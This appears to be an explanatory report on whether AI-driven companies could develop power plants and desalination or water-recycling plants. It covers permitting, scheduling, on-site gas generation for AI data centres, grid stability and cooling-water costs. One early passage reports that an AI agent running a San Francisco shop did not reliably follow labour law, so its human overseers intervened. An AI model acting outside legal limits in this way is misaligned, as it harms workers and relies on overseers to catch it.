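# Can AI-Driven Companies Build Power and Water Infrastructure? Permits, Capital and Construction Labour

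## What it takes to build a power or water plant

A power plant turns fuel, sunlight or another energy source into electricity. A desalination plant removes salt from seawater or salty groundwater, and a water recycling plant cleans sewage so that people or factories can use the water again. Utilities and private companies have built all three for decades from designs that large engineering firms know well, but the work still takes years. Suppose a company could have as many AI planners, engineers, lawyers and accountants as it wanted for the price of computing time. What would stop it from building quickly?

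### AI companies and AI-driven companies

"AI company" usually means a business that makes and sells AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People run these companies, and when one orders a power plant, human executives sign the contracts, even if software did much of the drafting. An AI-driven company is one in which AI does most of the planning, design and management, whatever the company sells.

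The AI-driven companies so far are tiny. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that the startup Andon Labs handed to an AI agent, along with $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. After five months a little over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the AI had cost to run, and Andon Labs had stepped in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law. Nextgov's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that a café managed by an AI has not made a profit either. The startup Skyfall AI has had somewhat better results. Its agents run three small online businesses, and a human owner approves the most important decisions. The Next Web's *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses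 it acquired* (2026) found that one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue. Another was earning slightly less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge.

This is weak evidence for or against AI-run power plants. A small shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might lose money under any manager, and Andon Labs opened it to find out where the AI fails, not to make a profit. It seems more useful to assume that AI management will eventually work well and examine the remaining obstacles.

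"Existing engineering" means designs already built and run at commercial scale. Gas turbines, solar panels, batteries and large conventional reactors qualify, as does reverse osmosis, which pushes water through a membrane that holds back salt and impurities. Fusion does not qualify, and neither do robots that could build a plant without a human crew. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to make in factories, are a borderline case. Technology companies have signed agreements to buy their power, but Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, still counts them among the novel technologies. The phrase covers knowledge of how a turbine works, for example, but not ownership of a factory that makes turbines.

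### Units and present demand

Engineers rate a power plant by the electricity it can deliver at any one moment. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Stansbury, Marchese and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, say a five-acre data centre might draw 5 MW with ordinary processors and 50 MW with specialised AI chips. They report that the largest sites the top three American operators were building or planning in 2025 would need up to 2 GW, and that some campuses at an earlier stage could draw 5 GW. American waterworks are rated in millions of gallons a day. One million gallons is about 3,800 cubic metres, or one and a half Olympic swimming pools, so a plant rated at 50 million gallons a day can fill about 75 such pools daily.

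Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) study *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, and around 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the world consumed, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030. In the United States, they already use 5.9% of all electricity, according to a BloombergNEF estimate in Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*.

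Data centres take less time to build than most of the plants that could supply them. A typical one takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). ACP's *The Cost of No New Clean Power in PJM* (2026) gives five to seven years from development to operation for a new gas plant. SEIA's *Solar + Storage* gives American averages of 4 years for combined-cycle gas plants, an efficient type, 1.44 years for solar and 15.3 years for nuclear. ACP and SEIA are trade groups for clean power and solar respectively, so both gain if gas looks slow. But Stansbury and colleagues, who have no such stake, also found that gas projects without equipment already under contract would probably have to wait until the 2030s.

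One forecaster expected roughly 37 GW of American data centres to open in 2027, but land clearing had not begun for about 20 GW of that by early August 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026). The biggest obstacle was access to electricity.

### One project from start to finish

Two firms usually share the work, a developer and an engineering, procurement and construction contractor. The developer picks the site, negotiates with the landowner, applies for permits and a grid connection, raises the money and finds a buyer for the power. The contractor then designs the plant, buys the parts, builds it and gets it running. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, describes this division for solar projects, and it holds broadly for other plants. An AI-driven company would most naturally be a developer, since nearly all of that job is analysis, paperwork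 and negotiation.

A developer that wants to build a 500 MW gas plant starts with site control, a legal right to use the land. It can buy or lease the land, or it can pay for an option, which is a right to buy later at an agreed price. An option costs little to abandon. The developer also needs a customer contract, in which a data-centre owner or a utility agrees to buy the electricity for many years. For a desalination plant, the customer is often a city or a water district.

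The developer then needs permits. The gas plant needs one for its exhaust and usually another for its use of the land. A desalination plant needs permission to draw in seawater and to discharge brine, the extra-salty water left over. Most permitting procedures give the people a project affects a chance to object, and the consultancy ICF warns developers in *What to look for in energy development project sites* that skilled opponents can use these procedures to delay a project for years.

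Only then can the developer expect large loans. According to ICF, a project that reaches the financing stage already has a customer, land, key permits (obtained or in progress), a chosen technology, and contracts with the firms that will build and run the plant. Few projects reach this stage. Banks have good reason to insist on all this, because a half-finished power plant earns nothing and has little resale value.

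The developer also orders the equipment: a turbine and transformers for the gas plant, membranes and high-pressure pumps for the desalination plant. Large electrical items can take years to arrive. The gas plant needs a pipeline, a fuel contract and an interconnection, which is the set of studies, contracts and works that join a plant to the grid. A water plant needs a source, such as an ocean intake, a well field or a city's treated sewage, along with the legal right to take the water and a main to carry drinking water into the city's pipes. The desalination plant also needs a large power connection because its pumps run on electricity.

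Earthmovers and concrete workers begin construction, followed by pipefitters, welders and electricians. Engineers then commission the plant by starting up each system, testing it and fixing what fails. A plant that feeds the grid needs outside approval before it can operate. In a project checklist from the Department of Energy (2015), the utility verifies the connection and then gives permission to operate. A waterworks has to show that its water is safe before anyone drinks it. If all goes well, the plant then operates for decades, and its sales pay back the loans.

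### Steps in parallel and the critical path

A developer can run many of these steps in parallel. It can negotiate with the landowner, the customer and the grid operator in the same month, and file for permits while engineers finish the drawings. It can even reserve a turbine before it has a permit, though it may lose its deposit if the permit never comes. Running steps in parallel saves time but puts money at risk earlier, so it suits richer companies better.

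Some steps must happen in order. Crews cannot install a turbine before it arrives, or test it before they install it. The longest chain of such steps is the critical path, and it sets the earliest date the project can finish. Every other step has some float, which is how long it can slip without moving that date. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, the scheduling guidance from the US Congress's auditors, defines both terms.

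This matters for AI labour, as a hypothetical schedule for the gas plant shows. The schedule counts months from the decision to build, and the developer orders the turbine on the first day.

| Step | What must come first | Months needed | Original schedule | Design time halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine manufacture and delivery | Nothing | 36 | 0–36 | 0–36 |
| Permits | Nothing | 18 | 0–18 | 0–18 |
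| Detailed design | Nothing | 12 | 0–12 | 0–6 |
| Foundations and buildings | Permits, design | 12 | 18–30 | 18–30 |
| Turbine installation | Turbine, foundations | 8 | 36–44 | 36–44 |
| Commissioning | Installation | 4 | 44–48 | 44–48 |

If AI engineers finish the design in six months instead of twelve, the plant still opens in month 48, because the turbine still arrives in month 36. The shorter design time only increases the design's float from twelve months to eighteen.

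If the manufacturer delivered the turbine in 12 months, the plant would open in month 42, only six months sooner, because the permits and foundations would now form the critical path. Halving the design time would still not bring the opening forward. If the permits also took just six months, the plant would open in month 36, and cutting the design time to six months would then bring the opening forward to month 30.

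An important exception would arise if the developer could not order the turbine until the design was complete. Each month saved on design would then shorten the whole project by a month. Developers avoid this where they can by choosing a standard model based on a rough design. Still, the exception suggests that faster thinking helps most with decisions that let a company join a long queue sooner.

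### Four ways a constraint can act

A schedule describes one plant, but estimating how many plants a company or country could build at once requires understanding how each obstacle works.

A delay makes each project start later but does not limit how many run at the same time. An environmental impact statement, the full study of a project's effects that US federal agencies must complete before some approvals, still takes more than two years, as Stansbury and colleagues note. A company with a hundred projects could in principle wait out the hundred studies together and start building all the plants in the third year. (In practice the agency might run short of reviewers, and then the delay would turn into a cap.)

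A rate limit is a cap on how much anyone can build per year. If an industry can finish only ten plants a year, a hundred plants take ten years, however early the paperwork is ready. The United States has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data-centre capacity to the grid in one year, according to BloombergNEF figures in Hindustan Times. Utilities may well beat that record, but BloombergNEF calculates that even if they matched it every year, the country could be about 19 GW short by 2035, after counting the gas plants that data centres build on their own sites.

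Builders can overcome some constraints by paying more, either to outbid other buyers or to get suppliers to expand. BloombergNEF found that the cost of new American gas plants rose 66% between 2023 and 2025 (Marshall, 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*). The time needed to bring them into service rose 23% over the same period, so a single shortage can both raise costs and cause delays. For one wealthy company, a turbine shortage may be mostly a matter of price. But until factories expand, the shortage limits how fast buyers as a whole can build, because outbidding only changes who gets each turbine.

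A refusal is a decision by an authority, a court or an electorate that stops a project no matter how much the builder offers to pay. In 2026 New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply Project Jupiter, a data-centre development involving the software company Oracle. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle then issued a force majeure notice to protect itself if the project was delayed or cancelled. Companies normally reserve these notices for disasters outside their control. A developer in that position can appeal, look for another source of power or move to another state, and AI could prepare all of those plans quickly. However, the developer still cannot use the pipeline unless the regulators or a court reverse the decision.

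## Power plants that AI companies build for themselves

Connecting a large American data centre to the grid can take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Since 2024, a growing number of companies, including some AI companies, have put power plants beside their data centres instead of waiting. Cleanview is a research firm that tracks these projects through permits, equipment deals and satellite images. The projects show how quickly a wealthy, impatient buyer can get proven equipment running, and what goes wrong when it rushes. They do not test whether AI can manage this work.

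Electricity is "behind-the-meter" when the customer generates it on its own side of the utility meter. The term covers very different arrangements, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, written for SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the AI and energy industries. At some sites the grid supplies the data centre and the generators are only backup. At others the grid and the generators share the load. An off-grid plant has no working grid connection. Many sites start off-grid and keep their generators as backup once the utility's line arrives.

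### The machines

Most of these plants burn natural gas. A gas turbine burns it in compressed air and uses the hot, expanding gases to spin a shaft. The heavy turbines that utilities favour produce about 400 MW each. In a combined-cycle plant, their exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, which produces more electricity from the same fuel. Manufacturers have sold the heavy turbines years ahead, so AI companies have turned to smaller ones.

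Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate power, and some of them once flew on aircraft. Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026) reports that ProEnergy, a Missouri firm, rebuilt eight engines for Elon Musk's company xAI, all of a type common on retired Boeing airliners. Piston engines work like those in trucks and ships. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

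| Type | Size of one unit | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Running without a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbine | About 400 MW | About 60% in a combined cycle, 40% alone | Awkward, because one failure removes 400 MW |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | 35–42% | Workable; ramps up in 5 to 8 minutes but needs batteries for AI loads |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 40–50% | Workable; one failure hardly matters, but there may be hundreds of engines to maintain |
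| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW, installed in banks | 50–60% | Needs supercapacitors and help with short circuits; unproven at a gigawatt |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | Burns no fuel | Hard at large scale, for reasons given below |

The efficiencies are engineering rules of thumb, and individual models differ by several percentage points. Buyers seem to care little about efficiency. Holbrook and colleagues argue that accepting 30% lower efficiency is an easy choice when a gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year. Cleanview estimates that income at only $10–12 billion, but even then, starting a year earlier is worth more than the extra fuel costs.

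Orders have shifted towards piston engines as turbines have sold out. In a September 2026 article, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

### Memphis, Abilene and Shackelford County

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, started the trend in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By the company's own account, which Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, relays, it built the Colossus 1 data centre there in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. It trucked in mobile gas turbines to avoid waiting for the utility. The site has since joined the grid. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its IT power, the electricity for the computers themselves, at 340 MW and lists Anthropic as the user.

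Colossus 2 opened in January 2026 and is much larger. Its power plant stands a short distance away in Southaven, across the Mississippi border. By June, satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. SpaceX's quarterly filing, as Heffernan reports it, gives a similar picture from the other side of the wires. The rated draw of the company's installed AI chips rose from 0.4 GW to 1.4 GW in the year to June 2026. (Rated draw is what the chips could use, and some of that power came from the grid.)

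xAI added about a gigawatt of computing in a year, relying largely on equipment that it is now removing. The company has agreed with state regulators to remove all 69 temporary turbines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). A permanent plant of 41 turbines, rated at 1.2 GW, is due to replace them. Colossus 2 has also joined the public grid, less than a year after it opened (Skidmore, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, 2026). Musk says the connection will supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility has not confirmed the figure.

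The Abilene campus in Texas has always been a poor example of an off-grid project, though it often appears in lists of them. The developer Crusoe is building it for Oracle and OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for the site six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Crusoe ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines in two batches. Oracle has described the plant as a backup to the grid, WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports. In September 2026, a Crusoe executive described a bigger role, telling Saxena (2026) in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that the plant supplements limited utility power until more grid capacity arrives. The plant could cover less than a third of the 1.2 GW that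 the first eight buildings will need.

Abilene's first two buildings, of 100 MW each, were running within a year. The next two were due in March 2026 but were still not online in June. Crusoe (2026) expected to finish all eight by the end of the year. The campus also went offline for days during its first winter. Cleanview cites faults in power and cooling equipment, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* attributes the outage to winter weather that disrupted the liquid cooling. The outage is therefore weak evidence against on-site generation.

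A better argument against AI companies building their own plants is that a company that can get a grid connection early may have no reason to. Amazon began building a grid-powered campus for Anthropic in Indiana at around the same time as work began in Abilene. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, the Indiana campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, while Abilene had a fifth of that.

The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will be a much clearer test of self-supplied power because it will have no grid supply at the start. Vantage Data Centers is building it for OpenAI, with piston engines from the energy firm VoltaGrid. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that this 1.4 GW site would start operating imminently. The permits suggest that only part of it could have, since VoltaGrid then had permission for 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas approved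 the full plant of 620 engines and 2,582 MW only in November, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, which described construction as well underway.

Smaller sites have gone further towards independence from the grid. Vantage has run a data centre in Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that the turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026 and the site switched to diesel generators.

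### Announced, ordered and running

Far more of this capacity is planned than operating. Cleanview counted 56 GW of planned on-site generation in February 2026. By July the count was about 90 GW at 59 sites, Axios reported, and by October it had passed 100 GW, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*.

An announcement is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Fermi America's website described its giant Texas project as under construction, but satellite images had shown no noticeable work for months. The company could not raise the money because it had no tenant. Many of the planned plants would also only supplement the grid. Occam Edge, a risk-analysis firm cited by Axios, found just 12 projects, totalling 10.6 GW, that would rely mainly on their own power.

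SemiAnalysis tracks binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, a stricter measure than announcements. By September 2026 it had counted 75 GW, including about 20 GW ordered between April and June. That total is hard to reconcile with Occam Edge's figure, even allowing for different definitions. Outsiders cannot fully check the count because its project list is a paid product, but individual entries do match other evidence. For instance, the 620 engines in VoltaGrid's permit are consistent with the "over five hundred" that Holbrook and colleagues report for Shackelford.

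Even a binding order may not lead to a plant. Crusoe withdrew from a $1.25 billion order for 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft startup that had never sold a power product, and bought 13 rebuilt jet engines from ProEnergy. Permit applications can also overstate how much power a site will generate. One Texas campus has applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted gas for only about 750 MW.

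| Stage | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Over 100 GW | Cleanview, October 2026 |
| Equipment on binding order | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Permitted in Texas | About 26 GW | Cleanview, November 2026 |
| Could open in 2027 if every project with a tenant keeps to schedule | 10 GW | Cleanview, June 2026 |
| Under construction | Up about fourfold since June | Cleanview, October 2026 |
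| Operating | Just under 4 GW | Calculated from Cleanview, June and October 2026 |

The operating figure combines two Cleanview statements, that 2 GW was running at four sites in June and that the total had nearly doubled by October. Holbrook and colleagues give about 3 GW, but they describe it in one place as the total expected by the end of 2026 and in another as already running. The two counts are compatible because SemiAnalysis measures the capacity of the computers and Cleanview measures that of the generators, and a site needs more generating capacity than its computers use.

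Building three or four gigawatts of capacity in a little over two years is an achievement for a method that hardly existed in 2023. One company built much of that capacity, and the total is about 5% of what SemiAnalysis says buyers have ordered.

### Why leaving the grid is hard

American power systems run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and the generators on them turn in step. When customers suddenly draw more power than the engines and turbines are supplying, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down. The frequency begins to fall at a rate of

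60 Hz × shortfall ÷ (2 × H × S)

where S is the total capacity of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the spinning mass alone could supply full output. Suppose H is 4 seconds and a data centre suddenly needs another 100 MW. On a grid with 500,000 MW running, the frequency starts to drop by 0.0015 Hz a second, and nobody notices. In an off-grid plant with 1,000 MW running, it drops by 0.75 Hz a second. Within about a second it could be low enough for protective equipment to start disconnecting machines.

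The plant's governors, which control the fuel valves, have to respond before then, and they can do so only if the running generators have spare capacity. Another swing may come before the plant has recovered from the last one. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) gives a method for adding up the effects of successive swings and calculating how large a swing a given set of generators can take.

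An off-grid plant also needs its own spare generators, because it can't rely on other power stations to cover for a failed one. A large part of the appeal of small engines is that they require less spare capacity. Suppose a plant must supply a steady 1,000 MW even if one machine breaks down while another is under repair. With 400 MW turbines, it needs three to carry the load and two spares, or 2,000 MW in all. With 4 MW engines, it needs 250 to carry the load, and if a tenth of the fleet is out of action at any time, a total of about 280 is enough, or 1,120 MW.

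Real plants exceed this minimum. Shackelford's permitted engines total 1.8 times the campus's IT capacity. Some of the excess runs the cooling, and the rest allows for repairs, breakdowns and sudden demand. In Caterpillar's example maintenance schedule, an engine has its first overhaul after 20,000 running hours, or about two and a half years. If Shackelford's 620 engines followed that schedule, crews would overhaul about five of them every week.

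Holbrook and colleagues report that off-grid projects plan for 99% to 99.9% availability, or 88 to 9 hours of outage a year. They put the average for the US grid at about 99.93%, or 6 hours. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* cites an anonymous data-centre financier who said some AI sites are running closer to 80% of the time. That figure is one person's estimate, and it includes downtime from causes other than power failures.

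Off-grid sites can also have trouble isolating short circuits. A short circuit normally causes a surge of current, which trips circuit breakers that cut off the damaged section. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells feed the site through electronics that limit them to between 1.2 and 2 times. So small a rise may look the same as heavy demand to ordinary breakers, and the fault could persist. A site connected to the grid avoids this problem because the grid supplies the surge.

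AI training makes all of this worse. Hundreds of thousands of chips calculate in unison and then pause together to exchange results, so their power demand jumps up and down. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Swings that small and brief would not change the electrical frequency much. But each one twists the shaft between turbine and generator, and if the swings repeat at the shaft's natural frequency, the twisting builds up and fatigues the metal.

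Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, and almost all said the physical stress was evident. One said that turbines at Colossus had cracked, and several described cranks breaking off small gas engines. Many of the people quoted by name sell equipment that would fix the problem, but *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) independently supports the diagnosis. It simulated a set of gas turbines large enough to meet a data centre's peak demand and found that their output followed every swing in the load. The paper concludes that turbines alone are unsuitable because the swings could damage them. Deep swings also increase pollution, because modern low-emission burners work properly only above roughly half of full output.

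### Batteries, flywheels and supercapacitors

The usual remedy for sudden swings in the chips' power demand is to add batteries, which react faster than a turbine's fuel valve. They absorb power when demand drops and release it when demand jumps, which smooths the load on the turbine. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in the first phase at Colossus 1. It plans 3.3 gigawatt-hours of them at Colossus 2, according to *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Batteries have become a standard part of gas plants for AI. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which builds such plants, says battery power averages half of gas capacity across its data-centre customers.

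A flywheel stores energy in a heavy spinning wheel. A synchronous condenser is in effect a generator with no engine attached. It spins freely, resists changes in frequency and can deliver the surge of current that breakers need. Supercapacitors hold much less energy than batteries but can charge and discharge very rapidly. Fuel cells depend on supercapacitors because they cannot raise their own output at once. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Bloom Energy, the main supplier, installs 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with an existing precedent of 58 MW.

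Operators sometimes also keep demand level by having the chips run dummy calculations during the pauses. This works, but it wastes electricity at a site that was already short of it.

Research on these remedies is encouraging but leaves much unsettled. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) cites simulations in which well-controlled storage steadied the frequency and helped a site recover from faults. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, reports a further gain from software that predicts the load one second ahead and prepares the batteries. But *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a study in which batteries could offset only 40% to 60% of the swings. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, told Malik that operators in the field have had to replace some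 batteries within months or even weeks.

These obstacles don't look permanent, since xAI has kept its sites running, but getting past them takes time. Joulent, a developer working with Chevron on a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas, moved its first power delivery from 2027 to 2028 to allow more time for engineering. Design work was apparently on the critical path, so faster engineers, human or AI, might have saved part of that year.

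Solar panels with batteries would avoid the air permit, the pipeline and the cracked shafts, but the installation would have to be very large. A steady load of 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, the site needs 4 GW of them to generate that much, plus batteries holding about 15 gigawatt-hours to get through a long night. All the batteries planned for Colossus 2 would last a little over three hours. A run of cloudy days would require far more storage or a second source of power. Because every source on the site feeds in through electronics, the owner also has to buy synchronous condensers to deal with the short-circuit problem.

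The best working example is a small data centre in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of outage a year, which may be good enough for some AI work.

### Who builds and runs the plants

xAI is unusual in building its own plant for its own use. Most AI companies sign contracts. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power.

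Several kinds of company do the work behind such a lease. At Abilene, Crusoe develops both the data centre and the power plant. At Shackelford, Vantage builds the campus while VoltaGrid supplies electricity as a service. Vantage has a similar arrangement with Liberty Energy, an oilfield-services firm, for up to 1 GW at other sites. According to BIC Magazine's *Vantage Data Centers and Liberty Energy announce strategic partnership*, the plan is for a Liberty subsidiary to own and operate the plants. Some manufacturers do more than sell machines. Bloom, for example, does most of the installation and maintenance of its fuel cells with its own staff.

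A deal from December 2026 shows how little of this an AI company has to do itself. The power producer Vistra, the oil company Diamondback and the developer Helix have formed a venture to supply 486 MW to an unnamed AI lab near Midland, Texas, from late 2027. So far the lab has only signed the power agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026). An AI company in this position decides where it wants capacity, how much interruption it can tolerate and how far its software will smooth the load. It also commits to paying for many years, because the builder's lenders insist on it. An AI-driven company could plausibly do all of that now, provided people trusted the agreements it signed.

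It would still need competent partners, and they are scarce. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that power companies and contractors are getting more and more calls from data-centre developers whose turbines have failed and who have no maintenance staff. Sheldon Kimber, who runs the Google-owned power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that the field is crowded with inexperienced teams. Kimber competes with these teams and so has a reason to criticise them, but the calls for help also suggest that many lack experience.

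## Water supply for data centres and cities

Almost all the electricity that a data centre's chips use turns into heat, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove it. Obtaining that water is an easier engineering problem than generating the power, and it costs an AI company far less. But two of the best-documented water projects in the United States stalled after obtaining permits, for reasons other than difficulty treating water. One was a recycling plant that xAI promised to Memphis, and the other was a seawater desalination plant for Corpus Christi, Texas.

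### Sources and treatment

The simplest supply is a well drilled into an aquifer, a layer of rock or sand that holds water. Fresh groundwater needs little treatment, but cities and farms often depend on the same aquifer, and heavy pumping can draw pollution into it.

Treated sewage is a steadier source because cities keep producing sewage during a drought. A city's sewage works removes most of the solids and organic matter. A recycling plant then adds chemicals that make fine particles clump together, and pushes the water through ultrafiltration membranes, whose pores are small enough to stop bacteria. It may also use activated carbon to trap many dissolved chemicals. Water Online (2026) lists all of these among the steps that reclaimed water may need before it is fit for a cooling tower.

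Those steps leave dissolved salt in the water, and evaporation concentrates it. If an operator lets the water in a tower become six times as salty as the supply, it has to drain one litre of every six supplied to keep the salt at that level. If the supply is saltier, the operator has to drain more.

Reverse osmosis removes the salt. Left alone, fresh water flows through a membrane towards the salty side, and the pressure needed to stop that flow is the osmotic pressure. It is about 27 bar for seawater (27 times the pressure of the atmosphere) and about 4 bar for brackish groundwater with a seventh as much salt. A plant has to push harder than that, and harder still as fresh water leaves and the remainder gets saltier. If a plant turns a fraction r of its seawater into fresh water, the pressure must reach at least

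27 bar ÷ (1 − r)

or 54 bar when r is one half. Pushing a cubic metre of water through a membrane at 54 bar takes 1.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), provided the plant recovers the energy in its pressurised brine. Pump losses, pre-filtering and the extra pressure needed for a useful flow bring a modern plant's total to somewhere between 3 and 4 kWh.

With r at one half, half of the seawater comes out as brine twice as salty as the sea. Coastal plants usually pipe it back into the sea, where it can sink and harm marine life if it doesn't mix quickly. For inland plants, the engineering firm CDM Smith names two alternatives in *brackish water for data centers*: injecting the brine into deep wells, and zero-liquid discharge, which means extracting water until only solids remain. Zero-liquid discharge takes a lot of energy. The inland city of San Antonio already desalts brackish groundwater by reverse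 osmosis at its H2Oaks plant, according to North Texas e-News.

### Water and power for a 1 GW campus

Data-centre companies often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", which means that the same liquid circulates past the chips. The loop loses almost no water, but its heat has to go to other equipment, such as a cooling tower, which evaporates water, or a dry cooler, which blows air over sealed pipes. A closed-loop campus can therefore use a great deal of water or hardly any. The University of Houston's *thirsty data* estimates that the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene would use 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year if water-cooled chillers removed the heat from its closed loop. With a hybrid system that also uses air, the estimate falls to between 0.6 and 1.3 billion.

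A common planning figure for evaporative cooling is 1.8 litres of water per kWh of electricity. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 litres, and draining a sixth of the supply to control salt brings the total to about 1.8. The University of Houston's estimate for Abilene works out at 1.8 to 2.7 litres per kWh, so the planning figure may be low for West Texas, though it is high for some other places. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a trial by the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory in which a data centre used 1.27 litres per kWh, then 0.70 after the laboratory added a partly dry cooler.

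A campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 million kWh a day. At 1.8 litres each, it needs about 43,000 cubic metres of water a day, or 11 million gallons. Now suppose that all of it comes from the sea, at 3.5 kWh per cubic metre:

43,200 m³ × 3.5 kWh = 151,200 kWh a day, or an average of 6.3 MW

That is about 0.6% of the campus's power. Even with the highest Abilene estimate and 4 kWh per cubic metre, the share is only 1.1%. Pumping the water to a site 500 metres above sea level would add around 3 MW, plus losses to friction in the pipe.

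Avoiding evaporation takes more power than desalting the water would. Evaporative cooling typically needs 25% to 35% less power than dry cooling at the summer peak, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. Eric Masanet, a sustainability researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace in *A simple AI query uses a bottle of water* (2026) that cooling with liquid adds about 10% to a data centre's power draw. If that means 100 MW for an evaporative system at this campus, a dry system would need another 33 to 54 MW on the hottest days.

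| Cooling at a 1 GW campus | Water per day | Power to desalt that much seawater | Extra cooling power at the summer peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, at 1.8 litres per kWh | 43,000 m³ | 6.3 MW | None (baseline) |
| Hybrid, scaled from the Abilene estimate | 5,000–11,000 m³ | 0.8–1.6 MW | Somewhere in between |
| Dry | Almost none | None | 33–54 MW |

Dry cooling saves water overall, but less than the table suggests, because it uses more electricity and many power plants evaporate water too. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) models both effects hour by hour and finds that air-cooled data centres used nearly half as much water in total as evaporative ones, although the water used to generate their electricity rose by about a third. The extra cost can be small. One Californian site that switched to dry cooling saved 3.4 million gallons of water a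 month, and its total costs rose by 0.7%.

A daily average also hides peak demand, which is the hardest to meet. Cooling towers evaporate the most water on the hottest days, when households are watering their lawns, and a city has to size its pipes and treatment works for that peak. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) argues that many American communities lack the spare peak capacity, which can push operators to use dry cooling when the power grid is under the most strain. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, estimates that new water capacity for American data centres would cost $10 billion to $58 billion, according to an article by Danelski for the university. That estimate assumes enough water is available.

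### What desalted water would cost a data centre

In a 2026 *Water Research* paper, Vishnu Sree Shanthanu Katakam and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin worked out what would be needed to cool data centres with water unsuitable for drinking. The fullest popular account is Infobae's *Un estudio propone usar agua salada y contaminada* (2026).

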